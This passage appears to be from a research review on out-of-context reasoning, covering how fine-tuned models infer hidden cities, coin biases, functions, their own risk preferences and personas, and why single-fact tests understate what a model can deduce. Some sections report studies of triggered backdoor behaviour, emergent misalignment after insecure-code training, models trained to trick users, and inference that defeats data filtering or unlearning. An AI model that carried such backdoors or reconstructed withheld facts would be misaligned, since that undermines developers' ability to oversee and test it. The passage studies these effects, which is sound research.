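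The same reasoning works for almost any three known cities. Let $u$ be an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the Earth towards the hidden city, $a_i$ a similar arrow towards a known city, $d_i$ the distance between the two cities along the surface, and $R$ the Earth's radius. Then

$$u \cdot a_i = \cos(d_i / R).$$

Each distance gives one linear equation for the three coordinates of $u$. Three distances are enough to solve for $u$, unless the three known cities lie on one great circle.

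The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, so that it wouldn't match a figure the model had memorised, and rounded the result. This turns each circle into a band about 400 km wide, but the errors largely cancel out over many distances. If they were independent and the known cities lay in all directions, an ideal calculation from 500 distances would place the hidden city to within about 10 km.

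After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's estimates of the distance to new faraway cities were wrong by 283 km on average. But when the researchers asked which city the number stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time, not counting refusals. These are averages over ten fine-tuned models, each with different numbers for the cities. GPT-4's distance error was smaller, at about 180 km.

The model also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the other four choices came from neighbouring countries. The researchers count this as a two-hop question because the model must first infer the country. They used only foods whose country GPT-3.5 could identify, so it had already learned the second fact. If the model always chose the right food when it could identify the city, and otherwise picked at random from the five, it would score about 65%. Its 57% is not far below that, so it seems to have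 lost little at the second step. Models lost much more in the semi-synthetic experiments of Balesni and colleagues, which also combined a new fact with one already learned.

Two features of the task made it easier than it sounds. Every prompt began by explaining that a GPS company gives real cities code numbers, so the model didn't have to discover that the number stood for a city. The hidden cities were also famous. When the researchers tried Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 answered "Istanbul", even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Apparently, the model used the distances to find roughly the right area, and its existing bias toward well-known places determined which city it chose there.

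### Checking for lucky guesses

Models favour famous answers, so a correct answer alone is poor evidence of inference. For questions without multiple-choice options, Treutlein and colleagues set a baseline by measuring how often the model gave each correct answer when asked about something else. In the locations task, the baseline is the average probability of the correct city over shuffled questions, so it includes the probability that the model answers "Paris" when asked about the number for Tokyo.

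A model that answers "Paris" to every question about the five numbers is right about one of them, so it scores 20%. Its baseline is also 20%, which correctly indicates that it has learned nothing about the individual numbers. The same method gives a baseline of 1 in 19 for the functions task if the model always names one of the 19 functions it trained on.

The untrained model would be a simpler baseline, but it often refuses to identify "City 50337", so almost any fine-tuned model would look good by comparison. The researchers did use it as the baseline for most multiple-choice questions about the cities, where it has to pick an option.

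### Coins and hidden variables

The coins task tests whether a model can learn a frequency. Each document gives the result of a single flip of one of four coins. Two coins are fair, one favours heads and one favours tails. The biased coins land on their favoured side 70% of the time in half the experiments and 80% in the other half.

It takes many flips to distinguish a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8. After $n$ flips, the expected numbers of heads are $0.7n$ and $0.8n$, a difference of $0.1n$. The number that actually comes up varies around these values with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, which is $0.458\sqrt{n}$ for the first coin and $0.4\sqrt{n}$ for the second. To be wrong only 10% of the time with either coin, the cut-off between them must be 1.28 standard deviations from both expected values. So

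$$0.1n = 1.28\,(0.458 + 0.4)\sqrt{n}, \qquad \sqrt{n} \approx 11, \qquad n \approx 121.$$

With 121 flips, the best rule is to choose 0.8 if more than about 91 are heads. An exact calculation by Treutlein and colleagues gives 122 flips, or 200 for an error rate of 5%. Each coin had 1,500 training documents, so the model had plenty of evidence.

When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, but the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. From the strength of this preference, the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Training had left information about the exact bias in the weights, but a user couldn't have relied on a single model's answer.

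The models may have struggled partly because they learned exaggerated biases. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they predicted heads with a probability above 0.9. Nobody knows why, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5 could usually tell which way a coin was biased but not whether it was biased at all, while GPT-4 could do both.

In the parity task, the hidden values are eight variables with meaningless names, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each document adds up four to six of them, sometimes repeating one, and states whether the total is odd or even. Most documents don't determine any variable on their own, but together they do. For example, if $A+B+C+D$ is odd and $B+C+D+E$ is even, then $A$ and $E$ must differ. The model needs five-term sums to tell which of the two is 1, because swapping all the 0s and 1s doesn't change whether a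 sum of four or six terms is odd or even.

GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct value of a variable, compared with 50% for a guess. It could also use the values in other tasks, such as choosing between two words in a short program. Llama 3 8B and 70B beat the baseline too. The 8B model was better at stating the values, and the 70B model was better at some of the tasks that used them.

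### Functions, with and without names

For the functions task, Treutlein and colleagues gave 19 simple functions random six-letter names. A typical document was a short program that applied one of these functions to a number, followed by the output. On average, the model saw each function applied to each whole number from −99 to 98 about 13 times.

GPT-3.5 could then write a correct Python definition for most of the simpler functions, but not consistently. It defined $x-1$ correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined $x+5$ correctly. It often answered $x+1$, $x+2$ or $x+3$ instead, so it had evidently found the right kind of function but not the exact number. In a separate experiment the model could define functions such as $x+883$, so unfamiliar numbers weren't the problem. It sometimes replied with text like what Python prints for a function object, perhaps because the random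 name began with "py".

The model could also find an input that produces a given output, although the training documents only went from input to output. This looks like an exception to the reversal curse. The researchers suggest that once the model had identified the function, it could apply what it already knew about inverting functions. It couldn't do that with an arbitrary pair of names such as Russ and Hay.

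In a harder test, the model had to combine two of the functions it had inferred. This was too hard without practice, so the researchers trained it on combinations of eight functions and tested it on combinations of others that it had seen only one at a time. The model exceeded the baseline by 20% when adding or subtracting the outputs of two functions, but by only 6% when applying one function to the output of another.

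Applying one function to the output of another is a two-hop question. The model learned both hops in fine-tuning, and the intermediate number is the bridge entity. A weak result on this task fits the failure of GPT-4o and other models to combine two invented facts. The better result for adding and subtracting matches Greenblatt's finding that models do better at sums than at nested questions.

In all of these tasks, the hidden value belongs to a name such as "City 50337", and the model could store what it learned with that name. The mixture task has no names. The researchers chose two of five functions, and each document showed three inputs with their outputs from one of the two, picked at random. Nothing in the documents indicated that there were two functions. When the model was later asked to select every function that might have been in use, it did badly but better than the baseline,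 and it also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were. Even without names, the model could still associate what it had learned with the format of the documents.

### When the inference happens

Treutlein and colleagues think the model infers the hidden value during fine-tuning, not in the forward pass that answers a question, because the training documents helped less in the prompt than as fine-tuning data. They tested this by putting 10, 100 or 200 of the documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been trained on them.

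This model did worse than the fine-tuned ones on every task. It did no better than its baselines on cities, coins and parity, and increasing the number of documents from 10 to 200 made little difference.

The comparison is inconclusive. The researchers chose tasks to show what fine-tuning could do and didn't search for the best prompts. They also didn't let the model write out its reasoning, which might have helped a great deal. With the city documents in the prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than a fine-tuned model. Recent models can do far more in a single pass, so the argument from GPT-3.5's failure may not apply to them.

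Fine-tuning isn't better than prompting in general. Even in this study, models were better at applying one function to the output of another when the examples were in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that fail at simple reversals and deductions from their training facts, and finds that models generalise differently when the facts are in the prompt.

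The type of inference may explain these results. Deducing something from two stated facts is easy once both are in view, but estimating a coin's bias takes many observations, each nearly useless alone. Training suits this kind of estimation because it changes the weights slightly after each batch of documents, so small pieces of evidence can accumulate.

### A single added vector

A later study suggests that the change to the weights can be very simple. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied grokking. They repeated the locations and functions tasks on Google's Gemma 3 12B, with one hidden city or function at a time. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside them. For an input $x$, a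 layer that would have produced $h$ now produces

$$h' = h + BAx.$$

The added part, $BAx$, could be different for every token. Wang and colleagues recorded it at 20 tokens of a training document and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage, and nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line. The fine-tuning had in effect taught the layer to add a constant vector $v$, so that $h' \approx h + v$.

If that is all the fine-tuning does, a single vector should work in place of the matrices. The researchers took the average direction of $BAx$ and added it to the original model. On the functions task, this worked in early layers, though less reliably than the full LoRA. They also trained vectors from scratch and added them only where the code name appeared. On both tasks, these vectors did about as well as LoRA in a single layer, or better.

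One possible explanation is that the original model already has an internal representation of the hidden value, which it uses for many purposes. Fine-tuning would then find a vector that leads from the code name to this representation. This would explain how a model trained on distances can answer questions about food. The model would already know about Paris, and training would only have to connect "City 50337" to that knowledge.

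The geometry may help explain how training finds the connection. A statement about the distance to Nairobi becomes easier to predict if the model treats the code name as any place on a circle of that radius around Nairobi. Only a place near Paris makes all the statements easier to predict, so the small changes to the model from thousands of documents should add up in the direction of Paris and mostly cancel out in others.

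If this account is right, the food question may not require two hops. Once the code name leads to the model's representation of Paris, the model can look up the food as it would for the city's real name. That may be why it lost so little accuracy at this step. Training would already have linked the code name to Paris in the weights, one of the three places where facts can meet.

A constant vector can produce the behaviour, but nobody can yet read the hidden value from it. A natural candidate for the London vector is the difference between the model's state for "London" and its state for "City 12345". Adding this difference works in early layers, but the vectors that training finds are usually very different from it. They also vary with the random seed used in training. Applying the logit lens to the vector for Tokyo gave only unrelated fragments such as "teger" and "URI".

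The result also depended on how much of the model the researchers trained. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to all layers, which is more common, Gemma learned the training task but could barely use the hidden city or function elsewhere. Applying LoRA to a single layer worked, probably because it left less room for memorising the training data. Even then, the results for Tokyo were above chance only in a few middle layers.

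The single-vector explanation may also apply when models infer facts about their own behaviour. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the analysis to models fine-tuned to write insecure code or to play a game called Make Me Say. But a single constant vector can't fully explain the original locations task, in which one model learned five cities at once. In that task, the added vector must at least depend on which code name is in the text.

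### Newer models and pretraining

The original results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old. The work on Gemma 3 seems to be the closest to a replication on a newer model, and it only partly succeeded. Nobody appears to have repeated the five tasks on the leading models of 2026. GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability may improve with scale, but differences in how OpenAI built or fine-tuned the two models could also explain the gap.

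The training data were also made for the experiments. Each set of documents had one topic and a consistent format, while ordinary text mixes relevant evidence with unrelated material. Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could reconstruct information that its developers had removed from the training data. They thought 2024 models were unlikely to do this in realistic cases, although the variety of pretraining data might help as well as hinder.

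Small networks can infer hidden values during pretraining. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers from scratch on calculations about 5,075 real cities, each with a code name such as "c_1234". The training data included distances, angles, areas and other results, but no coordinates. When a network was trained on all seven types of calculation, its hidden states formed a recognisable map of the world. It had no earlier knowledge of real cities to link to the code names, so it must have built the map from the calculations.

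*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found something similar in GPT2-XL, an older language model design, trained on random walks through Manhattan. Nearly all the street intersections could be read from its hidden states. For 99.3% of the intersections tested, changing the encoded position made the model's next move reach a nearby destination in at least one of the situations tried. These networks had to use the map only for the kinds of problem they were trained on, whereas GPT-3.5 had to put what it had inferred into words when it named Paris.

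Adding cities to such a map later can be difficult. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis, and introduced them by fine-tuning. When the new examples gave only distances, the network could use the new cities only for distance questions. When the examples gave angles, it could also use the cities in other tasks. Combining distances with another type of calculation often gave worse results than leaving the distances out. A network that had seen Atlantis from the beginning of training placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their location wasn't the problem.

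This seems at odds with GPT-3.5's success, since half of its evidence about each city consisted of distances. But GPT-3.5 already had a representation of Paris, while the network had none of any city in Atlantis. Similarly, other models already had a representation of Norway but not of Hay. The compass directions may also have helped GPT-3.5, as angles did in the Atlantis experiment.

Whether a model can build on what it inferred in pretraining may also depend on luck. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small networks on the same kind of city data. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples,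 the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups.

On these mixed questions, the networks' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 reached 30%. On new questions of the kind they had trained on, the median network scored 89%, and networks that failed the mixed questions did as well as those that succeeded. Neither the pretraining loss nor an ordinary test would have identified the successful networks.

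The difference came from their internal maps. In a separate version of the experiment, adding the true coordinates to the hidden states raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while adding the coordinates of the wrong cities had no effect. Yang and Park also trained two poor networks to reproduce a good network's hidden states, which raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%, whereas training them to reproduce its outputs left them at about 7%.

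A similar effect appeared on two-hop questions in Pythia, a family of open language models trained several times with different random seeds. When a weak model with 160 million parameters learned to reproduce the deep-layer states of a stronger one, it scored 40% on new questions, compared with 26% for a control. Reproducing the early-layer states made no difference. If the largest models vary in the same way, a single model's failure to infer a hidden value is weak evidence about other models, including one with the same design and training data.

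## Inferring a person's or a model's character from scattered examples

A hidden value can also be social, such as a person's identity, a character's preferences or a model's own taste for risk. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose between options such as a small guaranteed reward and a 50% chance of a large one. Some models learned to take the gamble and others the guaranteed reward, and no example labelled either option as risky. When asked to describe its disposition when choosing between two lotteries, a model trained on gambles could answer "Risk-seeking", as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

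A model can learn to gamble without being able to describe this behaviour, so researchers have to test the behaviour and the self-description separately. A model that correctly describes itself as a risk-taker may have inferred this from what its training examples had in common. Alternatively, according to the stereotype explanation, training may have activated a stock character familiar from pretraining, such as a gambler who takes chances and also calls himself a risk-taker.

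The two explanations overlap, because picking the known type that fits the evidence is an inference, much as GPT-3.5 picked Paris from the cities it had already learned about. But a model that relies on stereotypes should fail when the hidden value matches no familiar type. It should also acquire traits of the chosen type that the training data gave no evidence for.

### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

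*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* repeated the risky-choice experiment on Google's Gemma 2 9B. After fine-tuning, all of the model's answers about its attitude to risk matched its training. Accuracy was lower for other traits. Models trained to write insecure code described this behavior correctly in 82% to 85% of responses, compared with 56% to 72% for models trained to trick a user into saying a secret word.

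One of the questions about risk asked the model to say in a single word whether it preferred risk or safety. A model trained to pick gambles could answer "risk" by making one more risky choice, without describing itself. Another question told the model that fine-tuning had changed how it chose between lotteries and asked it to guess the change. Answering that is closer to stating an inference, but a model might still say "risky" just because the concept of risk had become unusually active in it.

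Wang and colleagues showed that adding a single vector can replace fine-tuning on a hidden city, and they found the same for risky choices in Gemma 3 12B. This time they could partly interpret the vector using the logit lens, which gave "cautious", "cautions", words for reduction in several languages, and "clarinet" for a model trained to play safe. If the vector leads to a concept the model already has, as it may for cities, it could make the model choose the safe option and also make "cautious" a likely word when someone asks about its character, without the model reviewing its past choices.

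*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from this experiment. Models could still describe their attitude to risk when they had learned only a vector, and the paper takes this as a sign that the description comes partly from an introspective mechanism. The result fits both interpretations, because it shows how little training had to change but not how the rest of the network used the change.

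One way to separate them is to ask the trained model about somebody else. If the concept of risk is active everywhere, the model should also tend to describe strangers as risk-seeking. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used this kind of control on models' ordinary behaviour, such as whether they give in when a user pushes back. The correlation with what models did was only 0.24 when they predicted their own behaviour from the exact test items, and 0.28 when they predicted the behaviour of capable AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves were at least as good a guide as the model's own, so these self-descriptions were apparently descriptions of AI models in general. That doesn't refute the risky-choice result, where opposite training produced opposite descriptions, but it shows that a plausible self-description can easily contain nothing specific to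 the model giving it.

Some evidence contradicts the broadest version of the stereotype explanation, in which all bad training activates one reckless character. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* took vectors that made a model describe its code as insecure and applied them to the questions about risk. Only about 10% of the responses were then risk-seeking. The two traits evidently have separate representations.

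Models that learned a conditional behaviour could not always report it. Betley, Bao and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that these models could report having a trigger. In Wang and colleagues' version of the experiment, Gemma 3 followed the trigger almost perfectly on new examples, but was worse than the untrained model at reporting that it had one. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes this kind of self-report as unreliable unless researchers train models to give it.

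### Preferences that fit no familiar type

A more demanding test gives the model preferences that no stock character has. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented preferences for 100 characters, each with a different kind of purchase or decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. Five attributes described every option, and each attribute had a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100. The character always chose whichever option $o$ had the higher score

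$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, adjusted to a common scale. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no help.

The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. By contrast, the training text of Karmim and colleagues stated every friend and enemy outright. Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the weights behind the model's new choices and, in separate prompts, asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. These are the correlations:

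| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the choices and assigned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights behind the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row, the control for prior knowledge, shows that the models hadn't simply guessed what most buyers want. They also couldn't have taken the answers from a ready-made character, although they might still have used familiar concepts one at a time, such as a dislike of noise. The reports were much less accurate than the choices. With a correlation of 0.54, they accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights the model was using.

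It is less clear that the models introspected. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) count a report as introspection only if it depends on internal states in a way the input can't explain and the model represents those states as its own. They accept that this experiment has strong controls against inference from the input, but note that the model may be recalling stored self-knowledge rather than observing its decision. This matters less for out-of-context reasoning, because a weight that no document states is an inference even if the model made it during training and only recalls it later.

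Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tracked when the ability to report appears. They trained Qwen 3 32B on 100 such characters and tested it at two points:

| | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the choices and assigned weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reported weights and weights behind the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model was already choosing well at the first point but could barely describe its preferences. None of the later training required it to describe them. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, but none learned to report their preferences accurately, and in the 4B and 8B models the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which nobody has explained.

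The delay probably has a cause already seen in the experiments on new facts, where a first hop stored too late in the network was of little use. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the fine-tuned changes layer by layer, they found that the later version of the model depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. They also trained a 14B model that had failed to report its preferences, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became markedly more accurate. The parts of the network that put preferences into words may be able to use only those stored early, so preferences stored late would affect the model's choices but not its reports.

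A comparison of 32 pairs of models supports this. Both models in each pair had learned the same new character and chose equally well, but only one could report the preferences. The learned changes mattered most for reporting at layer 38 in both groups. For choosing, they mattered most at layer 38 in the models that could report their preferences and at layer 49 in those that couldn't. The two groups' results overlapped, so the method can't yet identify an individual model whose reports are wrong. A Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters also learned to report accurately, without the long delay.

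### Harmless details about one person

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, looked for broad changes in character after very narrow training. A model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as though it lived in the nineteenth century. In another experiment, they trained a model on details from the life of one historical person. Each detail was harmless and true of many people, but together they fitted only him, and the model took on his identity and outlook.

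Such details can identify someone quickly. If $c$ is a particular person and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are independent details, then

$$\frac{P(c \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(\text{not } c \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(\text{not } c)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid c)}{P(d_i \mid \text{not } c)}.$$

Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely candidates, and each detail is true of the right person and of one in five of the others. After four details, the right person's probability is only 0.6%. After seven it is 44%, and after ten it is 99%. A filter that checks the examples one at a time would find none that identifies anyone.

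*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) measured a similar build-up when the details were in the prompt instead of the training data. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B first-person answers about the life of an unnamed character, then asked the model for its name, birthplace, era and occupation, and for the most important person in its life. The model never took on the character's identity with one or two details, but did so in 10% of responses with six details, 25% with ten and 50% with 32.

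These averages cover 15 characters, and the results varied widely among them. The model adopted the more famous characters 80% to 100% of the time and the more obscure ones never. Five of the 15 were general types, such as an Athenian chronicler, so some of the failures may have occurred because there was no well-known life to recognise. But the pattern resembles GPT-3.5's preference for Istanbul over Ankara. The model can match scattered details to a well-known person, which is a more limited ability than inferring the character of an unfamiliar one.

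To find out whether the details have to belong together, researchers can mix details from different people. Sturgeon and colleagues did this in a test of what the model represented as true. They trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones by their hidden states, and scored two kinds of false statement: those the character would have believed, such as Darwin's contemporaries' belief that light travels through an aether, and those the character would have rejected. The figures show how much the text in the prompt favoured the first kind:

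| Text in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 details about the character | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 32 details about the other characters, mixed | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Encyclopedia extracts | 0.36 | −0.16 |

In Llama, the mixed details had about three quarters of the effect of the matching ones, although they fitted no single person. Most of the change therefore seems to come from a general impression of someone from the past. In Qwen, only the matching details had a positive effect, though the estimates are uncertain by about 0.4 either way. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't report this control for the identity questions, where it would be most informative.

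Adopting a character's identity also had a limited effect on the beliefs a model would defend or reason from. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in a character's voice, Llama gave the right identity 98% of the time. But when one of the character's false beliefs was presented as its own statement and challenged, the model defended the belief only 14% of the time. It used such beliefs in further reasoning in 35% of cases.

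### From sports and economics to politics

If models infer character from narrow examples, training one to prefer certain sports teams might also change its political views. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on about 100 examples of answering a question about its favourite team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South and the other teams from coastal states. The prediction was that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal.

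Nine questions, fixed in advance, asked the models to rate their support for various causes and parties from 0 to 9. Both models' ratings changed a good deal, but in much the same way. Both became more favourable to gun rights, usually a conservative position, and to abortion, usually a liberal one. Both occasionally rated gay marriage 1, while the original model almost always rated it 9. When asked to explain a rating of 1, the Southern model sometimes replied that it should have been 9. The coastal model gave a nonsensical explanation for one answer, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

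Both the Southern and the coastal model rated gay marriage lower after fine-tuning, so the teams' regional associations can't explain the change. Without the coastal model for comparison, the Southern model's lower ratings might have been mistaken for evidence that it had inferred a Southern conservative character. Both models may have learned to voice opinions, which the original model usually denied having, or fine-tuning may have made their answers noisier. Training a third copy on blunt opinions with no regional association, such as favourite colours, would help to test the first possibility.

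Carry-over did appear in a larger study with richer training examples. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, all factually defensible and confined to economics. On other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, the right-leaning version moved right and the left-leaning version moved left. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. On a standard opinion survey, the shifts were in the expected directions but small. The partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

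An economics answer that argues for free markets is much stronger evidence of the speaker's politics than the name of a baseball team, which may be why this experiment worked. The studies also used different models. Graham and colleagues got similar results from questions about music, but those answers portrayed a conservative, working-class country fan or a progressive listener, so the character was nearly explicit.

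To control for associations from pretraining, they put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. This usually moved its answers on other subjects in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but much less. The model must already have linked economics to the other subjects, and fine-tuning strengthened that link. The right-trained models also preferred to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise. Being a conservative economist doesn't explain these preferences, so part of the effect is probably a loose association with the word "right". All of these scores measure changed behaviour, since they come from answers on other subjects and not from the model's account of its own politics.

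### How far stereotypes explain the results

The fullest version of the stereotype explanation comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave harmfully elsewhere. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the persona selection model, which holds that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining. On this account, insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards those characters and their other habits.

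Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of these characters. They identified internal features that fine-tuning had strengthened, and found that amplifying a single feature made up to 62% of a normal model's responses misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same content did. The familiar character seems to be part of the explanation, but the form of the examples also matters.

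Other explanations don't involve a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one in which features that appeared together in pretraining are stored close together, so training on one also affects the others. In another, fine-tuning makes the model follow instructions more readily and see hostile intent in them. The persona account also leaves open how consistent the new character will be, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out. Because the account fits both a coherent historical figure and a muddled sports fan, it is hard to refute unless it predicts in advance which one will appear.

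### Recognising a chatbot from its replies

A model cannot have learned a stereotype about an invented character during pretraining. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini about three invented chatbots. Pangolin, taken from Berglund and colleagues, speaks German. Albatross answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. For each chatbot, the models read 300 questions and answers describing it, but no examples of its replies. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation. Here, the models saw some replies and had to infer which chatbot wrote them.

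The researchers put example replies in the prompt as if the model had written them, then asked the model for its name and how it behaved. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It gave that name 49% of the time with no example replies, so the German replies multiplied the odds of that answer by more than five. Models that hadn't been trained on the descriptions never identified themselves as any of the chatbots.

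GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, Axolotl and Albatross, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give that name. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three. Imran and colleagues note that these two names take more tokens to write, but GPT-4o was also worse at describing how those chatbots behave, which name length can't explain. Recognising German may be easier than noticing that most words begin with vowels.

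In a second experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven stages on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels, then asked for its name with no examples in the prompt. The descriptions helped it learn the behaviour: a model trained on them began half of its words with vowels after four stages, while a model without that training took all seven to reach the same level. But the model trained on the descriptions called itself Axolotl most often after the second stage. By the sixth, it did so less often than before the first, although its behaviour had become more like Axolotl's. Its behaviour was therefore a poor guide to whether it could identify itself as Axolotl, though forgetting might explain the decline.

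Even the model's success with Pangolin may not involve two hops. The model could have recognised that the replies are in German and then recalled which chatbot answers in German, which would be two hops with the description as the bridge. But the descriptions could instead have tied the name "Pangolin" so closely to German that any German text makes the name more likely. Imran and colleagues suggest questions that the model shouldn't be able to answer from an association alone, such as which chatbot would not have written the replies, or whether the model's own name is that of an amphibian. They did not report results for either question.

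## What tests of single facts miss

Tests of what a model knows usually ask for one fact at a time, such as who Bo is married to or where Ana was born. If a model is meant to know little about people, a low score on thousands of these questions shows only that it usually can't supply those facts when asked directly in those words. The score doesn't measure what the model could work out from whatever it still knows. High scores are also limited evidence, because a model that can state a fact may be unable to use it.

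Developers can try to keep a model ignorant in several ways. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes training models from scratch on text where placeholders replace the names of people, places and events, so that the models can't connect facts with a name. But a description such as "the woman who discovered radium" contains no name, so a model might still learn facts about her that questions using her name wouldn't reveal. Other developers filter a dangerous topic out of the training data, or train a finished model to forget particular facts (unlearning).

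### More conclusions than facts

If $N$ entities each have $d$ outgoing relations, the number of chains with $k$ hops is

$$N d^k.$$

Zhang and Chen built artificial worlds of 500 entities with ten outgoing relations each. Each world has 5,000 facts, 50,000 two-hop chains and, by the same calculation, 500,000 three-hop chains. A tester could ask about all 5,000 facts without asking about any of the 550,000 chains. On average, each fact appears in 20 two-hop chains, ten times as the first hop and ten times as the second. Removing one fact from a model should therefore change about 20 two-hop answers.

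The number of multi-hop questions grows faster when there are more relations. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses 500 people and 20 possible relations, and the chains that start from only 100 of those people give 800,000 three-hop questions.

These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Many chains are trivial (the spouse of Bo's spouse is Bo), and a tester can estimate a model's accuracy on all 50,000 two-hop questions to within five percentage points by sampling about 400 at random. Sampling is less useful when only a few conclusions matter. If 50 of the 50,000 would reveal something harmful, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none of them.

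Chains also leave out conclusions that require comparing two facts, such as whether two people work for the same company. There are about 12.5 million ways to pair 5,000 facts. Nearly all of the pairs are pointless, but nobody can tell which ones are useful from a list of single facts.

### A small example with a grants panel

Suppose that four documents state one fact each. Carla owes Bo a favour, Bo is married to Ana, Ana has applied to the grants panel, and Carla sits on the grants panel. A tester asks for each fact separately:

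| Question | What the answer needs | Covered by the four single questions |
|---|---|---|
| Who does Carla owe a favour? | one fact | yes |
| Who is Bo married to? | one fact | yes |
| Which panel has Ana applied to? | one fact | yes |
| Which panel does Carla sit on? | one fact | yes |
| Who is married to the person Carla owes a favour? | two facts in sequence | no |
| Which panel has Bo's spouse applied to? | two facts in sequence | no |
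| Which panel has the spouse of the person Carla owes a favour applied to? | three facts in sequence | no |
| Does Carla sit on the panel Ana has applied to? | two facts side by side | no |
| Should Carla help decide on Ana's application? | all four facts, and some idea of how favours work | no |

The last question is the one people would care about, and answering it takes more than looking up facts. A model has to have learned that a favour owed to a husband might influence a decision about his wife. It could learn this from novels and news reports about other people, so filtering every fact about Carla, Bo and Ana out of the training data wouldn't prevent it. The model might then need only the four facts, perhaps from a user's prompt, to identify the conflict of interest.

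The training documents may also never mention the favour. If the minutes of 30 meetings show that Carla nearly always votes for Bo's proposals, a model trained on them might infer some obligation between the two. A question about the favour would then test an inference, although it looks like a request for a single fact.

### Three mistakes in reading a score

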